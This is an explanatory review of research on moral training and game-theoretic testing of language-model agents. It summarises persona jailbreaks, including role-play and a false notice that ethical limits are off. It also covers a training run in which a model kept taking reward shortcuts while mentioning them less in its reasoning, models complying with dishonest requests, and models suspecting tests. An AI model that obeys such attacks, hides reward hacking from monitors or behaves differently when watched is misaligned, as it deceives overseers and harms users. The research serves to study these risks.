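In *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, Singh (2026), of the security company AIM Intelligence, tested whether moral training protects models from hostile personas. The study used three open models released in 2024: Gemma-2-27B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B.

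Each model played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against tit-for-tat. One version learned from the game reward alone. Another also received a moral reward for its actions, following the method of Tennant and colleagues. A third instead received a score of 0 to 4 from Claude Sonnet 4.6 for its written reasoning. Nobody checked these scores against human moral judgements.

Singh then gave the models 30 short stories with four possible choices each. In one, a poor family cannot pay for a sick child's medicine while a wealthy customer waits. Each choice's ethical score was the average of its ratings, from 0 to 1, for harm, deception, manipulation, selfishness and unfairness, so lower was better. The ratings came from a single research group that did not measure how well its raters agreed, so the scores are safer for comparing versions of a model than for judging how ethical any one version is.

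The five attacks worked in different ways:

- a pragmatic argument against following moral rules;
- a claim of expert authority;
- role-play as a ruthless fictional character;
- a false notice that the model's ethical limits were switched off;
- an argument that the apparently immoral choice is the moral one.

The table shows how much the ethical score worsened under attack. The models in this experiment saw no attacks during training.

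| Model | Training | Score without attack | Average worsening, all attacks | Worsening under role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | none | 0.048 | 0.162 | 0.217 |
| | game reward only | 0.046 | 0.153 | 0.229 |
| | moral reward for actions | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0.096 |
| | reward for reasoning | 0.032 | 0.031 | 0.093 |
| Gemma-2-9B | none | 0.050 | 0.180 | 0.196 |
| | moral reward for actions | 0.072 | 0.046 | 0.192 |
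| | reward for reasoning | 0.067 | 0.061 | 0.221 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | none | 0.086 | 0.046 | 0.069 |
| | moral reward for actions | 0.065 | 0.043 | 0.065 |
| | reward for reasoning | 0.072 | 0.027 | 0.079 |

For Gemma-2-27B, either kind of moral training removed about four fifths of the damage from attacks, and role-play caused about 60% of what remained. In the medicine story, the trained model sold to the family when nobody attacked it but to the wealthy customer when playing a ruthless character. The smaller Gemma model resisted the other four attacks, but role-play harmed it as much as before training. The Llama results are inconclusive, because the attacks had little effect on the untrained model and the margins of error overlap.

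A written safety instruction was a poor substitute for training. Adding one before the role-play text improved the scores of the four Gemma-2-27B versions by 1% to 14%, but worsened the scores in six of the eight cases with the smaller models.

### Was it the moral reward that protected the model?

A model might become more resistant simply because its training includes attacks. To test this, Singh added personas to a quarter of Gemma-2-27B's training episodes and gave some versions of the model a random reward between 0 and 4. The experiment used 205 stories and five runs.

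| Training | Average worsening under attack |
|---|---|
| None | 0.175 |
| Random reward, no personas in training | 0.177 |
| Random reward, with personas | 0.168 |
| Moral reward for actions, with personas | 0.045 |
| Reward for reasoning, with personas | 0.030 |

Including attacks in training gave no measurable protection without a meaningful reward. The attacks may not have been necessary either, since the earlier experiment achieved similar protection without them, although on different stories.

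The effect of the moral reward for actions is harder to explain. Gemma-2-27B already cooperated in more than 95% of rounds before training, so this reward applied to only 10 of 3,040 training samples. The random reward matched the reasoning score, which applied to every sample, so it was not a fair comparison for such a rare reward. Singh acknowledges that some other property of rare rewards could explain part of the effect. The study also had no version trained on an AI judge's scores for something other than morality, such as clear writing. Such a version would help show how much of the protection depends on moral content.

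### A more resistant model with worse moral judgement

Singh also asked the models 200 yes-or-no questions from ETHICS, a set of moral questions with agreed answers. Moral training lowered Gemma-2-27B's accuracy from 78% to 66.5%, whichever moral reward was used. The model still answered in the required format, so the drop came from changed judgements. The experiment with five runs found almost the same drop, while random rewards caused none.

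Moral training made the model's choices in the stories more stable, but it reduced accuracy on direct moral questions more than any attack on the untrained model did. Under a role-play attack, the untrained Gemma-2-27B still answered 69.5% correctly, more than the morally trained versions did with no attack.

Accuracy did not fall in the smaller models. Gemma-2-9B's rose slightly, from 81% to 83% or 83.5%, and Llama's stayed near 63%. But under some attacks, the trained Gemma-2-9B gave no readable answer to more than half of the questions, so its accuracy figures under attack are unreliable.

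### What changed inside the network?

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer's activity can be written as a list of numbers. Singh recorded layer 21's activity in trained and untrained versions of Gemma-2-27B as they read stories with attacks, then subtracted the untrained model's average from the trained model's. The result is a direction, a pattern of increases and decreases across 4,608 numbers.

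Singh then added a large multiple of this pattern to the untrained model's activity. The average worsening fell from 0.173 to 0.054. Full training reduced it to 0.030, so the pattern alone achieved 83% of that reduction. ETHICS accuracy fell by 3.5 percentage points, compared with about 11 for training. Adding the pattern at other layers did not help, and adding much more of it eventually left the model unable to answer.

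One direction can therefore provide most of the protection, but the test was set up in a way that favoured this result. Singh chose the layer and strength after looking at results, and calculated the direction from the same attacked stories used to test it. Singh also did not remove the direction from the trained model, so the experiment does not show that the trained model relies on it.

Measured in the same way as the 83%, the direction provided slightly more than 80% of full training's protection against role-play. Singh concludes that the direction works poorly against role-play, where it reduced the ethical score by only 29%, but full training reduced that score by only 40%. Role-play remained dangerous with the direction mainly because it was still dangerous after full training.

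Singh also tested attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another, by switching off 160 of them one at a time while the trained model was under a role-play attack. The model's choices became noticeably less ethical in 25 cases and more ethical in 38. This suggests that some heads help the model resist the role it is given, while others help it play that role. The counts are uncertain because the test used only 30 stories and treated a change of 0.02 in the average score as meaningful.

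### Attackers that adapt

Singh describes the results as an upper limit on how well persona attacks work, because the attacks were in the system message, which usually sets a model's instructions. But the attacks used a fixed set of wordings, and small changes in wording affected the results. Gemma-2-27B trained on the reasoning reward had an ethical score of 0.045 when role-playing a generic character, 0.125 as one named character and 0.175 as another. An adversary could try many characters and keep the one that worked best, much as the learners in Piche and colleagues' study found false claims that their bargaining partner would accept.

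## Does behaviour learned in one game carry over to other tasks?

Even without an adversary, an agent may stop behaving well when its task changes. Suppose a language model learns to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma by answering "action1". It may have learned to choose the action that raises the total payoff, or only to answer "action1", and both would earn the same reward in training. To tell which it learned, researchers need a task in which the two lead to different choices.

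### From the Prisoner's Dilemma to four other games

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant and colleagues trained the small model Gemma2-2b-it on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1. They trained a separate version on each of four rewards for 1,000 episodes, and repeated the training five times. The table shows what the versions learned against a tit-for-tat partner.

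| Reward | Formula | Learned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | own payoff | nearly always defected |
| Utilitarian | own payoff + other's payoff | cooperated |
| Deontological | −3 for betraying a cooperator, otherwise 0 | almost never betrayed a cooperator, and usually cooperated |
| Mixed | own payoff, minus 3 for betraying a cooperator | avoided betraying cooperators, and cooperated about half the time |

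The selfish version earned fewer points against tit-for-tat than it would have by cooperating steadily. This is probably because training scored each answer only on that round's points, so defecting always earned more.

The researchers also tried to undo selfish training by switching to a moral reward after 500 episodes. The models then defected less, but by the end of training they cooperated less than models given only moral training, perhaps because their moral phase was half as long. In later tests the two groups played much alike, but the retrained models fell further short of the moral standards.

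Each model then played five games against a partner that moved at random. The moves had new names, "action3" for cooperating and "action4" for defecting. The deontological model almost never defected in any game after its partner had cooperated, and it mostly defected after its partner had defected, so it was responding to its partner's last move. The utilitarian model almost always cooperated, regardless of what its partner had done or what the payoffs were.

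### Only one game could expose the habit

The table shows the two players' total payoff in each game. The last two columns give the average total when the partner moves at random.

| Game | Both choose action3 | One of each | Both choose action4 | Average if the agent chooses action3 | Average if the agent chooses action4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 6 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Stag Hunt | 8 | 3 | 2 | 5.5 | 2.5 |
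| Chicken | 4 | 5 | 0 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Defective Coordination | 2 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 4 |

A model that always chooses action3 gets the best average total in the first three games and loses nothing in Bach or Stravinsky, where the players only need to match. Defective Coordination is the only game in which maximising the total requires a different choice, but the utilitarian model still chose action3 there. That choice also lowered the model's own score, which averaged 0.5 points instead of 2, although the prompt asked it to maximise its own score.

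The training reward explains why. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the utilitarian reward equals 2 points, plus 2 if the model cooperates, plus 2 if its partner does. Cooperating therefore adds 2 points whatever its partner does, so the model could learn the better move without using the payoffs.

The deontological model's success is harder to interpret. The researchers counted action4 as a violation whenever the partner had just chosen action3, even in Defective Coordination, where choosing action4 betrays nobody and both players do best by choosing it. In that game, keeping the norm means following a rule about action labels. The model applied a conditional rule to new action names rather than repeating one answer, but the test cannot show that it recognised betrayal.

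### Changing the names and order of the moves

The new names were also similar to the old ones. The cooperative move still had the lower number and came first in the payoff table. Tennant and colleagues tried several larger changes.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| "action2" now means cooperate and "action1" defect | the selfish model looked very moral, and the moral models looked worse |
| rows or columns of the payoff table swapped | little change |
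| both rows and columns swapped | the selfish model cooperated more than the moral ones |
| payoffs described in sentences | little change |
| flatmates deciding whether to clean, with no numbers | choices closer to random, but still leaning the way of the training |
| "a game" with no payoffs at all | most models still chose an action, and the deontological model favoured action3 |

The models kept choosing the name they had learned, even after the cooperative move was given a new one. A model that understood the payoffs would have switched to the new name. In the last test, the deontological model preferred one action although neither was cooperative. These results suggest that the models had habits tied to the labels and their order.

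Gemma2-2b-it is a very small model and had to answer without reasoning, so larger models might learn more general rules. The study also lacks a useful baseline, because the untrained model mostly failed to answer with either label, even when told which moral value to follow.

### Teaching GPT-4o to calculate

*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* used a larger model and taught it to reason. The researchers wrote 400 worked examples for each of two agents, with different payoffs every time. All the examples came from a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move. The "rational" agent maximises its own expected payoff. The "moral" agent maximises

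U = ½ × expected payoff with the actual partner + ½ × payoff if the partner used the agent's own strategy

The second half is a version of Kant's question of what would happen if everyone acted the same way.

The researchers tested both agents in this game and two others. In the trust game, one player can invest money, which then grows, and the other can return some of it or keep it all. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum, and both get very little if the other refuses.

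| Choice | Untrained GPT-4o | Rational agent | Moral agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate as first player | 97% | 100% | 98% |
| Cooperate after the first player cooperates | 98% | 0% | 89% |
| Cooperate after the first player defects | 2% | 0% | 6% |
| Return money in the trust game | 95% | 55% | 88% |
| Accept in the ultimatum game | 92% | 56% | 49% |

The rational agent behaved selfishly as second player, as intended, but always cooperated as first player, even when its own stated beliefs made this a poor choice. In one version, the payoffs were 45 for mutual cooperation, 10 for being exploited, 90 for exploiting and 15 for mutual defection. The agent expected its partner to cooperate 50% of the time if it cooperated and 47% of the time if it defected, so cooperating had an expected payoff of 27.5 and defecting about 50. The researchers suspect that their training data caused this, because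 it included many examples where cooperating first was the best choice. GPT-4o may therefore have learned an answer that was common in the data instead of learning to calculate the best choice, much as Gemma did.

Selfishness also carried over poorly to the other games. In the trust game, the rational agent returned some of the money in more than half of cases, although keeping it always earns more. In the ultimatum game, where accepting always earns more, the agent rejected every bad offer that would have earned it 15 points instead of 10.

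The researchers then asked the rational agent, the moral agent and untrained GPT-4o about driverless cars that must sacrifice either a passenger or ten pedestrians. All three always judged it right to save the pedestrians, so this question could not reveal an effect of training. The researchers also asked how willing each would be, on a scale from 0 to 100, to buy a car that saves the most lives. The rational agent's rating was 87.5 with a coworker on board but 20 with a family member. The moral agent's ratings were 67 and 66, close to untrained GPT-4o's 71 and 66.

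Self-interest could explain the rational agent's drop, but not why its willingness to buy a car that always protects its passengers was 0 with a family member on board. A self-interested buyer should have wanted that car most in that case.

In the last test, two copies of an agent sold competing products for 300 rounds. The price is 1.47 if each seller maximises its own profit given the other's price, and 1.93 if they maximise their joint profit. The moral agents charged the least. Their prices stayed above 1.47 when the prompt stressed long-run profit, and often fell slightly below it when the prompt encouraged undercutting.

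Low prices are good for customers, but the moral agent's formula predicts higher ones because it does not count customers. A seller that considers what would happen if its rival charged the same price should favour prices closer to 1.93, where each seller earns about 50% more than at 1.47. Training therefore changed the agent's prices, but apparently not through the principle it was meant to teach. The model may have learned a broader idea of decent behaviour from the examples. Chance may also have played a part, since there were only three runs per condition.

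### Adding a separate moral judge

If an agent's learned moral behaviour does not carry over reliably, a designer can add a separate program that judges the agent's options in each new situation. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this in MACHIAVELLI, a collection of 134 text adventure games with labels for actions such as killing, deceiving and seeking power.

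They first trained agents to score points in ten of the games. They also trained classifiers, programs that estimate whether an action involves a particular kind of harm, on other games in the collection. Whenever an agent had to choose, they combined the two:

new probability = (1 − α) × agent's probability + α × classifier's probability

Suppose an agent would attack a guard with probability 0.7 and sneak past with probability 0.3, while the classifier assigns these actions probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. At α = 0.5, the new probabilities are 0.4 and 0.6. At α = 1, the agent uses only the classifier's probabilities.

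The table compares steered agents with three others, one of which was penalised for harmful actions during training. Points are a percentage of those available, and violations are relative to those of an agent that acts at random.

| Agent | Points | All violations | Killing | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for points | 29.7 | 162 | 162 | 142 |
| Trained for points, with a harm penalty | 27.7 | 106 | 102 | 98 |
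| Steered, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 | 101 | 79 |
| Steered, α = 1 | 11.9 | 95 | 50 | 65 |

Each agent was steered against one kind of violation. The figures for killing and deception each come from agents steered against that behaviour, and the figure for all violations is an average over the steered agents.

Mujtaba and colleagues conclude that steering produces more ethical behaviour than the harm penalty. Steering did reduce violations further, but it also lost far more points. The penalty removed about 90% of the violations above the random agent's level and kept 93% of the points. Steering at α = 0.5 removed all of these excess violations but lost almost half of the points. Full steering halved killing compared with random play, but the agent scored no better than a random one. Steering's main advantage is that a designer can change its target and strength without retraining the agent.

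False alarms may explain some of the lost points. The classifiers were correct about 89% of the time on average, but only about 100 of the roughly 20,000 labelled choices involve killing. A classifier that catches 90% of killings and wrongly flags 11% of other actions would raise about 25 false alarms for every killing it catches, and each could steer the agent away from a harmless move that earns points.

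Steering against one harm can encourage another. Killing and physical harm tended to fall together, but deception and spying tended to rise. Mujtaba and colleagues suggest this is because lying is often the alternative to violence in the stories. When they instead used the classifiers to encourage harm, agents trained with the harm penalty killed and deceived almost as much as those trained only for points.

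### Moral theories in unseen dilemmas

*MoralReason* tried to build a moral theory into the model itself, using written dilemmas instead of games. Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned through each dilemma as a utilitarian, a deontologist and a virtue ethicist, who asks what a person of good character would do. Its decisions were used as the correct answers in training. In one dilemma, a soldier must decide whether to kill a wounded enemy who will soon be able to fight again. The utilitarian answer was to kill, and the other two were to refuse.

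The researchers trained a separate version of the small model Qwen3-4B for each theory. They used 119 dilemmas on which the theories disagreed and kept 50 others for testing. The test prompt did not mention any theory.

| Theory | Score before training | Best score during training |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.207 | 0.964 |
| Deontological | 0.207 | 0.657 |
| Virtue ethics | 0.586 | 0.586 |

The gains of 0.757 and 0.450 are easy to misread as increases in the share of correct answers. The score starts from the model's rate of agreement with each theory, then converts the three rates into shares that add up to 1:

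score = exp(rate / τ) / sum of exp(rate / τ) over all three theories

A small τ magnifies the differences. At τ = 0.1, for example, a model that agreed with the utilitarian answers 80% of the time and with the other two theories' answers 42% and 38% of the time would score 0.964.

The researchers also picked each model's best score from repeated tests on the same 50 dilemmas, which favours lucky results. This bias matters most for the deontological model, whose score peaked halfway through training and then declined. Training for virtue ethics brought no improvement, perhaps because the model's answers already favoured it.

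The utilitarian result is still better evidence of a general rule than Gemma's constant cooperation, because the test dilemmas were new and no single answer was always correct. But the test dilemmas came from the same collection as the training dilemmas, and Claude defined what counted as utilitarian, so a model could score well by learning how Claude tends to apply the theory to such cases.

### When narrow training spreads

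Training on one kind of request can affect a much wider range of behaviour. In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) started with a version of Mistral-7B trained only to be helpful, which gave unsafe answers to more than 90% of harmful requests. They then trained it on safe answers based on one of four sets of principles: consequentialist (judging actions by their results), deontological, virtue-based, or subordinate to human authority.

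Some versions were trained with safe answers only to requests involving harassment, or only to those involving illegal acts. They still became safer in other areas, such as misinformation. Even the least safe of these models gave harmful answers about 56 percentage points less often than the original model.

Under all four sets of principles, a model should refuse most harmful requests, so refusals alone cannot show which principles it learned. The researchers also asked the models whether they would endorse each of 360 statements about ethics. Consequentialist training made a model agree more with utilitarian statements and less with deontological ones, and deontological training did the opposite. Subordinate training had a less clear effect.

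Del Pinal and colleagues explain this with the idea that a language model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text, and that later training selects one of them. A few hundred examples could then have broad effects, because the model has already learned how such a character would behave in other situations. This might also explain why GPT-4o's moral agent set lower prices than its formula gives.

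When training affects behaviour broadly, the effect is not always predictable. The virtue-based model was safest after training on all kinds of harmful requests, but the consequentialist model was safest after training only on harassment. The study used one small model and two narrow topics, so these rankings may not hold more generally.

### Does rewarding moral reasoning change conduct?

A model that endorses a moral principle may not act on it, and Del Pinal and colleagues did not test whether the endorsed principles guided their models' choices. The same doubt applies to rewards for written reasoning. *MoralReason* gave its models 3 points for the right decision and took away 1 for the wrong one. It also added 0.3 points for each word in their reasoning that appeared on a list linked to the theory, up to 2 points.

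With these numbers, a model cannot make up for a wrong decision by using moral vocabulary, because it would earn at most −1 + 2 = 1, compared with at least 3 for the right decision. But a model that decides correctly can raise its reward from 3 to 5 by adding the right words, even if they played no part in the decision. The study did not compare models trained with and without the word reward, so the change in decisions may have come entirely from the reward for deciding correctly.

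Rewarding reasoning can affect choices. In Singh's experiments, a reward for reasoning made Gemma-2-27B choose more ethically in stories under attack, but it also lowered the model's accuracy on direct moral questions. Another model set the reward by judging the whole argument, which made it harder to earn with a few words.

Google has reported a case in which training changed a model's writing without improving its behaviour. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run that accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a way to earn reward without doing the task as intended. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

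| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words associated with shortcuts in the reasoning | fell by 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | rose by 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention | rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the signs in the solutions are a reasonably accurate measure of shortcuts, the number of shortcuts rose from 100 at the start to 126 by the end. Those the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from about 11 to 46, while those it did mention fell from about 89 to 80. Someone who read only the reasoning would therefore have thought the model's behaviour was improving.

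In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This suggests that the penalty made the model mention them less often. But the evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any released model, and even with the penalty, the model mentioned most of its shortcuts at the end.

Moral training could go wrong in the same way. If a designer penalises a model for writing that it wants to exploit its partner, the model can avoid the penalty by not writing this down, and still exploit the partner. Google cites the accidental run as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

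## Do simulated choices predict real ethical decisions?

An agent that behaves well in several games may still behave differently outside them. How well its choices in games predict real ethical decisions depends on whether the games measure a stable disposition, whether their payoffs represent anyone's real welfare, and whether the agent acts the same way when its choices have real consequences.

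### Changing the units of the payoffs

Multiplying every payoff in a game by the same positive number does not change the best move, so an agent that cares only about the payoffs should play the same way. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* tests this in 10,000 ten-round Prisoner's Dilemmas, in which each of five models played copies of itself. The payoffs were penalties to keep as low as possible. Each player received 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector received 0 and the cooperator received 10. The researchers multiplied these penalties by one of ten factors between 0.01 and 1,000 and wrote the prompts in five languages.

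| Model | Lowest cooperation rate at any scale | Highest cooperation rate at any scale |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40% | 49% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |

Every model's cooperation varied more than chance would explain. Grok mostly defected when the penalties were tiny and mostly cooperated when they were ordinary whole numbers. GPT also cooperated more as the numbers grew, while Qwen cooperated slightly less. Because the models moved in different directions, the average across all five varied by only 15 percentage points. People also respond to the size of the stakes, but the effects are usually modest and tend to go in one direction within a given game.

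Scaling the payoffs can change the choices of an agent that weighs more than the payoffs. Suppose an agent treats betraying a cooperator as equivalent to 5 penalty points. In a single round, defecting against a cooperator saves it 2 points at the original scale and 20 points at ten times that scale, so it would cooperate in the first case and defect in the second. A fixed moral concern of this kind might explain Qwen's slight decline in cooperation, but not why Grok and GPT cooperated more at higher stakes. The researchers suggest that models may handle small decimals differently because such payoffs are rare in their training text.

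When payoffs were small, the models did the opposite of what their personas called for. Once some penalties exceeded 1, Claude and Gemini followed the persona, while Qwen and Grok still did the opposite. Four of the five models were most sensitive to the payoff scale when prompted in English. The comparison between languages is imperfect because the Chinese and Arabic prompts listed penalties but asked the models to maximise a reward.

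### Splitting imaginary money

In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other has no say. The divider has no reason to fear retaliation, so researchers often use the game to measure generosity. Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on the game in *Benevolent Dictators?*, using ten neutral wordings of the request. Most models usually split the money evenly, whereas people give away about 28% on average.

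The models may not be more generous than people, because a model gives up nothing by sharing money it cannot use. Einwiller and colleagues mention this lack of self-interest as one possible explanation for the sharing. Another is that models default to an even split as a safe answer.

Some models also changed their answers for trivial reasons. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave away far more when the prompt called the currency "BTC" than when it called it "Bitcoin". It also became more generous as the sum grew, whereas people tend to become less generous. Several models gave away more when the researchers added the long system prompt from DeepSeek's own chatbot. Claude 3 Haiku stayed close to an even split throughout. Each model also converted its own written answers into numbers, and mistakes in that step may explain some of the variation.

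### Differences between models and versions

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* compares 25 models in 38 games. The models did about equally well in coordination games, but their cooperation rates in social dilemmas ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate in about 37% of single-round Prisoner's Dilemmas.

GPT-5 Nano played against other models and fixed strategies, while Opus played only against fixed strategies, with one trial for each combination of game and strategy. The difference in opponents probably explains little of the gap between them, because GPT-5 Nano cooperated only 2.1% of the time after its opponent had cooperated, compared with 92.8% for Opus.

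The smaller models all faced the same range of opponents, so comparisons between successive versions of them are fairer.

| Model line | Oldest version | Middle version | Newest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Mini models | GPT-4o Mini, 50.3% | GPT-4.1 Mini, 38.5% | GPT-5 Mini, 6.3% |
| Google's Flash models | Gemini 2.0 Flash, 8.3% | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.5% | Gemini 3 Flash, 56.8% |

A company that tested GPT-4o Mini and then upgraded to GPT-5 Mini would therefore have had a much less cooperative agent than the one it tested. A test result applies to only one version of a model, so each new version needs its own test.

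An average cooperation rate also doesn't show when a model cooperates. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 87% of first rounds and in more than half of ninth rounds, but never in the tenth and last, when its opponent could no longer retaliate. Opus 4.6 cooperated in nearly every first round and still did so in 57% of last rounds, compared with 10–20% for people. The paper suggests that Opus may value cooperation for its own sake, but adds that Opus may not have reasoned about the game's end. Opus's decline may also have little to do with the game ending, because some of the fixed strategies it played against always defected, and it usually stopped cooperating with opponents that defected. The last round is more informative than the average for predicting how a model will act when nobody can punish it.

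### Adding a moral setting

Most of these games used neutral labels for the moves. MORALSIM, the test introduced in *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, instead describes a moral conflict in words. It covers the Prisoner's Dilemma and a public goods game, in which two players pay into a pool that grows and is then shared equally. There are three moral settings:

- business partners have signed a contract to report and pool their true earnings;
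- competing AI companies can respect or violate users' privacy;
- competing manufacturers can make a household cleaner safe for the environment or save money by making it harmful.

Nine models played against opponents that always cooperated or always defected. A model's "morality score" was the share of rounds in which it cooperated or, in the public goods game, the share of its money it contributed. The table shows five of the nine.

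| Model | Neutral setting | Moral settings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.8% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4o | 20.1% | 68.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0% | 55.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.7% | 15.3% |
| Qwen-3-235B | 0% | 7.9% |

All nine models cooperated more in the moral settings, so the description of the situation affected their choices. The score is a debatable measure of morality, though, because it counts any defection as immoral, even against an opponent that always defects. Half of the opponents always defected, so a tit-for-tat player would score only a little over 50%. Claude's 55.8% may therefore partly reflect reciprocity, and Claude matched its opponent's previous move more often than any other model.

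All nine models cooperated less in games that would end early if the model's payoff fell below a set level. For most models, cooperation was highest in the contract setting, where defecting harms only the partner, and lowest in the privacy setting, where it harms outsiders. The researchers suggest this is because the players are partners in the contract setting and competitors in the other two.

Rewording the prompts changed the morality score by an average of only 1.8 percentage points. This test covered only GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 in two situations, but it suggests that some results are less sensitive to wording than those with "BTC" and "Bitcoin".

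### Paying to prevent a disaster

A stable response can still be a poor guide to an agent's concern for others if the agent would respond the same way when helping achieves nothing. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested for this with a game economists use to study climate change.

Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool ends below 120 units, a disaster destroys everyone's remaining units with probability p.

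- If the players split the cost equally, each pays 20 and keeps 20 for certain.
- If nobody pays, each keeps 40 with probability 1 − p, for an average of 40(1 − p).

Paying therefore improves the group's average result if p is above 1/2 and worsens it if p is below 1/2. If p is 0, paying only wastes money.

The table shows how much each player contributed on average when six copies of the same model played together. In the last three columns, the prompt used neutral wording and told each player that only its own final cash payoff mattered.

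| Model | No risk | 10% and 90% risk combined | No risk, selfish goal | 10% risk, selfish goal | 90% risk, selfish goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 19.9 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 35.1 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

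Under the original prompt, every model except Grok contributed almost the same amount whether the risk was low or high. By contrast, in an earlier study of people that Huynh and colleagues cite, half of the groups collected enough when the risk was 90%, but none did when it was 10%. Four of the five models paid even when there was no risk. Caution might explain paying at low risk, but not at zero risk, and concern for others can't explain it either, because the payment then helps nobody. The models probably paid because the prompt set a target and they took an equal share of it as the expected contribution.

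The models did adapt to some extent. When they played with scripted partners, the partners' contributions explained at least 69% of the variation in how much four of the models gave, while the level of risk explained very little.

The researchers also asked the models, outside the game, whether reaching the target or contributing nothing would pay more on average. Claude, Gemini and GPT mostly answered correctly and changed their answers as the risk changed, but their contributions stayed almost the same. A model's answer to a question about a dilemma may therefore poorly predict its choice, even within the same game. Malenfant also found that conduct differed greatly between two versions of one game.

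### Who is missing from the payoffs?

A payoff table settles in advance who is affected and what counts as harm. In a real decision, an agent has to notice both.

A payoff table can leave out people affected by a choice. In MORALSIM's privacy setting, the payoffs cover the two companies but not their users. Each company earns 1 unit per user. If both respect privacy, they split the users evenly. If only one violates privacy, it gets 75% of the users and the other gets 25%. The companies' total profit is the same in both cases, so a utilitarian reward that adds their payoffs would also be the same, even though one company violated its users' privacy in the second case. The moral formula of the GPT-4o agents that set prices as competing sellers also did not count customers.

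MORALSIM's prompts mention the users, but they also label the two options as privacy-respecting and privacy-violating, so the model does not have to discover the harm. An agent preparing data for a real company might see only a set of files and a deadline. The researchers also acknowledge that real decisions can differ in moral significance, in consequences for the agent, and in whether and when others find out.

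Defenders of games can reply that simplicity lets researchers isolate causes. Huynh and colleagues could set the risk to zero to rule out concern for others as the reason for paying. MORALSIM changed the story but kept the conflict between individual and joint payoffs, and the payoff-scaling experiment changed the size of the payoffs without altering the incentives. In records of real decisions, the sacrifice helping requires, the people who benefit and the chance of getting caught often vary together, which makes it harder to tell which of them influenced the agent.

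The reply convincingly defends using games to explain behaviour. Games are also useful for exposing cooperation that has little to do with anyone's welfare, such as paying to prevent an impossible disaster. But the reply does not show that success in a game is a good predictor of ethical conduct elsewhere, because an agent could weigh every listed payoff correctly and still overlook someone the designer left out.

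### Delegating decisions to AI

In most of these games, a model plays for itself, but in practice people often give an AI agent instructions, and it has to decide whether to follow them. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* cites experiments by Köbis and colleagues, who found that delegation can increase dishonest behaviour. According to the paper's summary, language models complied with requests to be dishonest 79% to 98% of the time, compared with 42% for human agents. At those rates, using models instead of human agents would increase dishonesty even if people did not ask for it more often. Newer models also responded less than older ones to measures meant to correct this behaviour.

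A model may share fairly when it plays for itself and still cheat for a user who asks it to, because its training also rewards following instructions. A cooperation rate does not capture this risk. To test for it, researchers have to give the agent an instruction that conflicts with someone else's interests.

Delegation can also help. Huynh and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who delegated their choices in the collective-risk game to artificial agents succeeded more often. The effect of delegation therefore seems to depend on the task and on the instructions people give their agents.

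### Models that suspect a test

Language models can sometimes recognise that a scenario is artificial. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models before their release. In one test covered by AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

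The figure shows that the model nearly always considered that it might be in a test, but not that it was sure of this or behaved differently as a result. The post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes awareness of a test from sensitivity to it. If a model notices every test but always acts the same way, its awareness does not make the results misleading.

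Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has some evidence that a model's awareness of being tested affects its choices. An AI judge reviewed signs of the model's internal state in audit transcripts of Mythos 5.2 and connected awareness of a test to a specific choice in 43% of them, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic's report gives little or no indication of how large the effect was, or whether it made the model behave better or worse.

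Test results will be too favourable if a model behaves better when it suspects a test, but they may be too harsh if it takes an obviously artificial scenario less seriously. Frequent suspicion also makes its effect on behaviour harder to measure. If a model considers in 96 of 100 cases that it might be in a test, only 4 cases remain to show how it acts when it does not.

### Models that treated the real world as a simulation

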